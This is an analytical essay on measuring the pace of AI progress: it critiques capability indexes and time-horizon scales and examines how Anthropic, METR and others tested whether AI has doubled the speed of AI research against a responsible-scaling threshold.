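Lewis separates two links, one from the score to what the test measures and another from what the test measures to the ability people care about. Both can be approximate if the question is only which model is better. Someone who gets six out of ten on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who gets four, but the scores don't show that the first person is 50% better. Claims about the size of a gap, or about whether one gap is larger than another, require both links to be almost exact.

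Lewis argues that the ECI fails this test because the size of its steps depends on assuming that every benchmark follows the same logistic curve apart from its position and steepness. Without that assumption, the ECI only puts models in order. Lewis also finds that models' ECI values correlate at about 0.97 with their ranks. A chart of ranks looks much like a chart of the ECI, even though ranks don't have equal steps, since a company could climb a hundred places by releasing a hundred slightly better versions of one model.

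A stricter method would require every benchmark to have the same steepness, so that each step on the scale changed a model's log-odds of success by the same amount on every test. But Lewis points out that equal steps in performance on benchmark questions are not necessarily equal steps in ability.

Lewis notes that each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about 6 points of average score on METR's tasks, so a steady rise in score appears as exponential growth in the horizon. Lewis suggests that the exponential comes from people rather than AI, because the time a person needs rises exponentially as a task gets harder for them. Steady gains in AI ability would then produce exponentially growing horizons.

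### Could two measures share the same error?

The ECI and METR's time horizons both grew faster from 2024, and many people treat this agreement as confirmation of the speedup. Lewis proposes that the same flaw could have produced both results, but calls the evidence far from conclusive.

The ECI includes many new benchmarks that appeared from 2024 onwards, mostly in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Lewis calculates that they separate models about 1.5 times as sharply as older benchmarks do, or about twice as sharply without the penalty that Epoch AI's method places on extreme values. If the new benchmarks suit reasoning models, those models pull away from the rest, and the index records part of the difference as higher general capability. WeirdML fits this explanation, since it is a single test that separates models less sharply and it showed no acceleration.

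The easiest quarter of METR's tasks are single software actions that take seconds, and most of the rest require many actions in a row. Small improvements compound over a long task. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step task 36% of the time, but at 98% per step it completes the task 67% of the time. Longer tasks should therefore separate models more sharply, and steady progress would seem to speed up when the frontier moves from the short tasks to the long ones.

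The dates fit the METR half of this explanation poorly. GPT-4 already had an average score of 36% in March 2023, so the frontier had passed the easiest quarter a year before the supposed break. GPT-4 may have failed some short tasks and completed some long ones, so the boundary is approximate. Still, every model in the baseline that starts with GPT-4 was past that point, and o3 and GPT-5 are 10 to 16 months ahead of that baseline on all three scales.

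Lewis's objection applies more strongly to the fits that start with GPT-2. GPT-3 scored 16%, below the boundary. Each doubling of the time horizon corresponded to a gain of about 4 points in average score between GPT-3 and GPT-4, and about 7 points between GPT-4 and GPT-5. The mix of tasks could therefore largely explain why the average score rose twice as fast between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

MATH Level 5 is one fixed set of questions published in 2021, so changes in an index can't have caused its break. But it is also the kind of test at which reasoning models do best, so it doesn't rule out Lewis's worry that general indexes lean towards such tests. The results on GPQA Diamond give that worry some support. The current ECI uses 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Refitting it with the share of mathematics and coding held constant over time could test this explanation.

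### Anchoring a scale to human time

One possible reply to Lewis is to measure AI systems by human working time, as METR does, because minutes have equal steps and a true zero. Employers also pay for work by the hour, so an AI system that can do tasks twice as long may be worth roughly twice as much. Someone who wants to know how much work AI could take over can ask whether the time horizon began doubling faster, without settling what capability is.

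Lewis accepts some of this but raises two problems. First, the length of a task depends on who does it. METR's own engineers were about ten times as fast as the people it hired on tasks from METR's code. Second, if each additional minute represented an equal gain in capability, the improvement from Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6, from about 5 hours to 12, would be larger than all previous progress in AI combined, which hardly anyone believes.

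The second problem disappears if equal steps are doublings instead of minutes, which is how METR draws its trend. Measuring in human time makes the question precise, but it doesn't require a logarithmic scale; the analyst chooses that. On the logarithmic scale the old trend is nearly straight, so a break can show, whereas in minutes growth accelerates every year and no break stands out.

### Judging a scale by its forecasts

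Another reply is that a scale doesn't have to be true if it is useful. An analyst can fit straight lines on several scales, convert the forecasts back into ordinary scores and keep the scale with the smallest errors. On GPQA Diamond, with the baseline from GPT-4, the log-odds forecasts miss the three later models by 9, 7 and 0 points, while the accuracy forecasts miss by 12, 13 and 9. On METR's tasks, the two scales have almost equal errors. On MATH Level 5, the log-odds forecast is closer for o1-mini and the accuracy forecast is slightly closer for GPT-5.

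This test can easily become circular. An analyst who picks the scale on which the 2025 models best fit the 2023 line has picked the scale with the smallest break. The choice has to rest on earlier scores or other benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, the earlier scores don't help, because a straight line accounts for 95% of the variation among the seven records in both accuracy and log-odds. The two forecasts for GPT-5 were 8 points apart, and nobody could have told from those seven scores in September 2024 which would be right.

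Forecasting is still the more practical way to test a scale. It penalises scales invented to fit past scores, though it doesn't show that a scale has equal steps. An analyst who chooses log-odds for GPQA Diamond now and writes down the reasons can test that choice on the next benchmark that starts with low scores. Epoch AI publishes its benchmark data for download, so others can repeat the test.

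### What survives a change of scale

Changing the scale doesn't change the order of models on a test, as long as higher scores stay higher. o1-preview beat every earlier model on GPQA Diamond whether we use accuracy, log-odds or any other such scale. The order can still change from one test to another. o1-mini scored 13 points more than o1-preview on MATH Level 5 and 9 points less on GPQA Diamond.

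Changing the scale doesn't change release dates either, so if an ordinary model matches a reasoning model's score after five months, it does so on every scale. We can use this catch-up delay to measure how far ahead reasoning models were without fitting a trend line or assuming that the scale's steps are equal. The delays below come from Epoch AI's ECI table for models released up to December 2025.

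| Reasoning model | ECI and error bar | First ordinary model to match it | ECI and error bar | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 12, 2024 | 135.2 (129.7–139.7) | Gemini 2.0 Pro, February 5, 2025 | 135.3 (128.9–137.5) | 4.8 months |
| o1, December 17, 2024 | 142.3 (139.9–143.8) | Qwen3-Coder, July 31, 2025 | 142.9 (138.3–145.0) | 7.4 months |

Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 came out in May 2025 with scores just above o1's, and the table doesn't mark them as thinking models. Counting them as ordinary models would cut o1's delay to about 5 months. But both can reason at length before answering, and a later Epoch AI table gives one shared ECI value to their runs with and without thinking. Their scores therefore don't show what they could do by answering directly.

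The error bars in each pair overlap heavily, which matters most for o1-preview. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 134.1, only 1.1 points below o1-preview. If o1-preview's true score was that much lower, an ordinary model matched it after 40 days. Measurement error is less likely to explain o1's lead, because the best ordinary model before July 2025, Grok 3, scored 138.7, below the bottom of o1's error bar.

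Refitting the index can also change the order of the models. In the later table, o1-preview is slightly ahead of Gemini 2.0 Pro, so the first ordinary model to match o1-preview is GPT-4.5, after 5.5 months. Qwen3-Coder no longer has a score, and Qwen3-Max-Instruct matches o1 after 9.2 months. The delay for o1 is about 7 to 9 months, depending on the data release.

The two delays allow a comparison of speed that doesn't depend on the scale. OpenAI's reasoning models went from o1-preview's level to o1's in 96 days. The best ordinary models took 176 days to cover the same distance in the earlier table and 209 in the later one, so they were about half as fast, however large that distance was. But OpenAI published o1's test results on the same day it released o1-preview, so it had made much of that progress before the 96 days began, which weakens the comparison.

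The ordinary models of 2025 were also not independent of reasoning models. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also released versions of Qwen and Llama models that it had trained on R1's answers. Other developers could use the same technique to make models that answer directly but have learned from long written reasoning. Some may also have used reinforcement learning on checkable problems. If Qwen3-Coder benefited from either technique, the 7-month delay understates how long ordinary training alone would have taken to match o1.

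## Judging 2026 models against the reasoning-era trend

Analysts now use the fast pace of progress that followed the first reasoning models as a baseline, and ask whether the models of 2026 improved even faster.

How far Claude Fable 5.2 is ahead of trend depends heavily on the baseline. The model set the ECI record of 174 in November 2026. Epoch AI's line for frontier models without reasoning training, extended to early that month, reaches about 146, and its line for reasoning models reaches about 168. Claude Fable 5.2 is therefore more than four years ahead of the old trend, but only about five months ahead of the reasoning-era trend.

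That five-month lead is recent. In June, Claude Fable 5 was less than a point above the reasoning line. Between Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.2, the frontier rose at about 27 points a year, almost twice the reasoning line's 14. But this rate comes from only two models, scored with different versions of the index. In early August, the same calculation would have shown no progress since June.

### Thresholds for a speed-up in AI research

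Whether the pace of progress has doubled is also a safety question, because AI systems that speed up AI research could help build their successors ever faster. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it manages severe risks from its models, includes a threshold for this kind of acceleration.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives the wording of the threshold in force that April. A model would cross it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if it caused "dramatic acceleration of (e.g., doubling) the pace of AI progress" by automating research. Anthropic also described the second condition as compressing two years of progress into one.

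Only the part of a speed-up that comes from AI counts, since hiring more people or buying more computers can also raise the pace. Anthropic therefore used the overall pace to rule out a problem, because AI is probably not speeding up progress if progress has not sped up at all. If there were a speed-up, its cause would still have to be found.

A new version of the policy took effect in July 2026. As Cotra summarises it, Anthropic must observe or expect progress at twice the baseline, which is the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research. The speed-up must also plausibly come from AI automating research rather than from faster growth in compute or other inputs.

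### Anthropic's slope-ratio test for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic measured the overall pace with its own version of the ECI, the AECI. The index covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. Few models and benchmarks connect the two sets of scores, so AECI values aren't comparable with public ECI values.

For each Claude model, Anthropic took the setting with the highest score, and it kept only models that advanced the company's own frontier. It then fitted two straight lines, one before a breakpoint and one after, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. It repeated this with the breakpoint at each of the three models before Claude Mythos Preview. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, and these are the breakpoints at the two ends of that range:

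| Breakpoint | Points per year before | Points per year after | Slope ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

The earlier slopes are almost identical, so nearly all the difference comes from the later ones. When the breakpoint is at Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview is the only model after it, and the later line covers 61 days. One extra index point for Claude Mythos Preview then adds 6 points a year to the later slope and almost 0.4 to the ratio. When the breakpoint is at Claude Opus 4.5, the later line covers 134 days, and the same extra point adds less than 0.2 to the ratio.

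A short last segment also turns a one-off jump into a large change of slope. If a model lands J points above a trend that rises s points a year, T years after the breakpoint, the ratio calculated from the endpoints is

slope ratio = 1 + J ÷ (s × T)

Nine days after announcing Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 and published an updated trend line, which rose 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line. A jump of that size, with no change in the underlying pace, would give a slope ratio of 3.6 after 61 days, 2.2 after 134 days and 1.4 after a year. Anthropic's two results are therefore roughly what a single jump would produce. Anthropic wrote that it did not know whether the steeper trend would continue.

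### Anthropic's checks and its explanation of the bend

Anthropic tested the ratio by removing groups of benchmarks and models. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model had looked like a break when it came out. It described the ratio as relatively stable under these removals, but concluded that the size of the bend varied significantly across its checks. A different, equally reasonable choice of benchmarks could raise or lower Claude Mythos Preview's score, and few of the benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model precisely.

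The error bars on Anthropic's chart are wide but may still be too narrow. They come from 100 refits, each on a random 80% of the benchmarks. Any two of these subsets share most of their benchmarks, so the refits tend to give similar results. If the index were a simple average of independent benchmarks, this method would give error bars about half as wide as they should be.

Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upwards, but gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the pace:

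- Staff who worked on the advances it could identify said that they had made them without significant help from AI.
- The bend reflects work done before Claude Mythos Preview existed, so any AI contribution came from earlier models.
- Technical staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive, which Anthropic estimated was too little to double overall progress.
- Early reports that the model had made major research contributions on its own shrank when Anthropic investigated them.

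The interviews are the most direct evidence but also the hardest for outsiders to check, because Anthropic kept the details of the advances secret. The point about timing is sound, but it shows only that Claude Mythos Preview did not cause the bend. It doesn't show how the model would affect later progress.

The productivity argument depends on how much a productivity gain speeds up overall progress, which is disputed. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold, roughly ten times the fourfold gain it observed. Cotra's estimate is far lower. Training compute also contributes to progress, so if it keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for the overall pace to double. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the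 square of the speedup in methods, which is four to nine times.

Cotra raises the gain needed to double progress to about tenfold because new ideas get harder to find. By November 2026, Anthropic's staff were informally reporting a 12-fold gain. That would be enough by Cotra's estimate, but it is less than a third of what Anthropic had thought necessary in April.

Claude Opus 4.7's score gives some support to the view that Claude Mythos Preview was a jump. It was about 1 point above the old trend line, or less than a month ahead, while Claude Mythos Preview was 5 months ahead. Anthropic's slope test excludes this result because the frontier includes only models that beat the company's best earlier score. But Claude Opus 4.7 was announced only nine days after Claude Mythos Preview, too soon to show whether using Claude Mythos Preview would speed up research.

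Epoch AI's estimate that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead in hacking skill also uses a reasoning-era baseline. The estimate's interval of 3 to 13 months includes the model's 5-month lead on Anthropic's general index, so the two figures don't show that its hacking skill had advanced further than its general ability, even though Anthropic restricted its release because of hacking.

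### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Seven months later, more models were available to test the bend on. METR had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about fifteen staff and reviewing internal data, including scores for unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarises the figures.

METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analysis choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, so the choices mattered more than the statistical error, as they had with Anthropic's breakpoints. METR also used other evidence to reach its overall judgement of roughly double, with a range of 1.3 to 3.

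Including models from all developers reduced the speed-up to 1.4 times. METR suggested that this may be because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

The unreleased models are the main evidence against a one-off jump. Mowshowitz argues that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Claude Mythos Preview with no other change of pace, but that the unreleased ones rule this out. Adding the newest models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to 1.9. If the jump had been the only change, the ratio should have fallen as more models were added.

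The formula for a jump supports the same conclusion, though less strongly. A year after the breakpoint, a 5.8-point jump alone would give a ratio of 1.4 if calculated from the endpoints, or up to about 1.6 if an analyst fits a line to evenly spaced models. Those values are at the bottom of METR's interval or just below it. METR was also confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, which weakens the explanation that Anthropic began training much larger models.

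METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed to its start in late 2025. It also listed reasons why the true acceleration could be smaller, including an unusually slow baseline period.

Readers cannot check much of this because Anthropic redacted details, including estimates of algorithmic improvement, key intermediate measures, and information about bottlenecks and forecasts. The company said the redactions were meant to protect information that could help competitors. The public case therefore rests mainly on the AECI, although METR did not base its own judgement mainly on that measure.

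### The same chart with the models grouped differently

dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart with different groups of models: public models only, Opus models only, and the largest Claude family at each date. A jump when the larger Mythos models arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fitted well. Starting the steeper slope ten weeks later, to give researchers time to benefit from the new model, changed that only to 1.69.

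These ratios fall within METR's interval, so the redrawing doesn't contradict its estimate. But it separates a jump from a faster pace, which a single ratio combines. If part of the year's gain was a jump, the pace to use in forecasts may be closer to 1.6 times the old one than to twice it. dprkay guesses that progress ran at about 1.5 times the old pace for much of 2026 and reached twice the old pace only recently.

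The grouping also makes it unclear how many of the chart's results are independent. dprkay infers that two of the unreleased models are versions of the same underlying models as public ones, because they share dates with them and score within 2 points of them. Without the Mythos models, the recent trend rises 34.8 points a year, faster than the 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. The smaller models can't keep gaining on the larger ones forever, so part of their rise may be catching up, perhaps by being trained on the larger models' outputs. dprkay also warns that the error bars are so wide that the whole pattern could be noise.

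Grouping the models by company suggests a different cause. nostalgebraist observes that each company's slope roughly doubled once, OpenAI's in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025. Anthropic's bend might then be the effect of large-scale reasoning training, arriving a year later than at OpenAI. If so, AI assistance isn't needed to explain it. The bend also appears in the public ECI, so Anthropic's choice of internal benchmarks can't be the whole explanation.

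The earlier ECI comparison of developers supports the first half of this argument, since Anthropic's pace rose only 1.2-fold after early 2024. But Anthropic was then gaining 13.5 points a year, already close to OpenAI's 14.8, so a late start in reasoning training doesn't easily explain a further doubling of its pace.

### When the estimate is close to the threshold

Small differences in wording matter when an estimate is near two. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic described AI's boost to the company's research as significant but short of a doubling. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) says the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that a factor above two was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that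 the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the threshold.

The rule for attributing the speed-up to AI matters just as much. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that if the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration, AI alone has sped progress up about 1.7 times. That is too little for a threshold that requires AI alone to double the pace, but it may be enough for the July version, which requires overall progress to double for reasons plausibly due to AI. Cotra concluded from METR's assessment that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

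On November 10, Anthropic reported in a filing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". A day earlier, it had written, with some uncertainty, that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that both statements can be true, because the first is about the company's research as a whole and the second is about a single model.

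### Fixed and moving baselines

A threshold that compares progress with the recent past can miss a steady acceleration, for example when the yearly gain on an index grows by 30% every year.

| Year | Points gained | Compared with the previous year | Compared with year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.0 | – | – |
| 2 | 13.0 | 1.3 times | 1.3 times |
| 3 | 16.9 | 1.3 times | 1.7 times |
| 4 | 22.0 | 1.3 times | 2.2 times |
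| 5 | 28.6 | 1.3 times | 2.9 times |

If the threshold is a ratio of two, comparing each year's gain with year 1's triggers an alarm in year 4, but comparing it with the previous year's never does. If the yearly gain instead rises by a fixed amount, from 10 to 15, 20 and 25 points, the year-on-year ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.25.

Anthropic's April test had a moving baseline, because the breakpoints were the three models before the newest one. If Anthropic applied the same rule to a model released in 2027, the earlier line would include much of 2026's fast progress, so a pace twice that of 2025 could look normal. METR's baseline has fixed dates. The July policy's baseline is also fixed in principle, but someone has to decide when AI began to contribute much to research.

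A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. Its benchmarks saturate, and METR noted that this was increasingly true of the ones Anthropic used. Refitting the index can also change the old rate. Anthropic put the trend up to Claude Opus 4.6 at 15.7 points a year in one analysis and 13.6 in another published nine days later. A new rate of 29 points a year would be 1.8 times the higher figure and 2.1 times the lower one, so whether the rate of progress has doubled depends on which figure is used.

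The old baseline period also becomes less relevant over time. Reasoning models alone nearly doubled the ECI's pace from before 2024, although nobody attributes that change to AI automating research. Once the pace settles at twice the baseline, the alarm stays on and can't signal the next change. A company can deal with this by adding a newer baseline and keeping the old one, because replacing the old one would reset the alarm just as progress became faster.

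### What to fix in advance

Before testing any model, a company that sets such a threshold should write down:

- the first and last dates of the baseline, and the reason for choosing them
- the benchmarks in the index, and a rule for recalculating both the old and the new rate whenever the index changes
- which models count, including unreleased models, different versions of one model, and models that don't beat the company's own record
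- the shortest period and smallest number of models from which it will calculate the new rate
- how it will separate a one-off jump from a lasting change of pace
- whether the central estimate has to reach the threshold, or only the upper end of its interval
- how much of the speed-up has to come from AI, and which outsiders will see the evidence for that share
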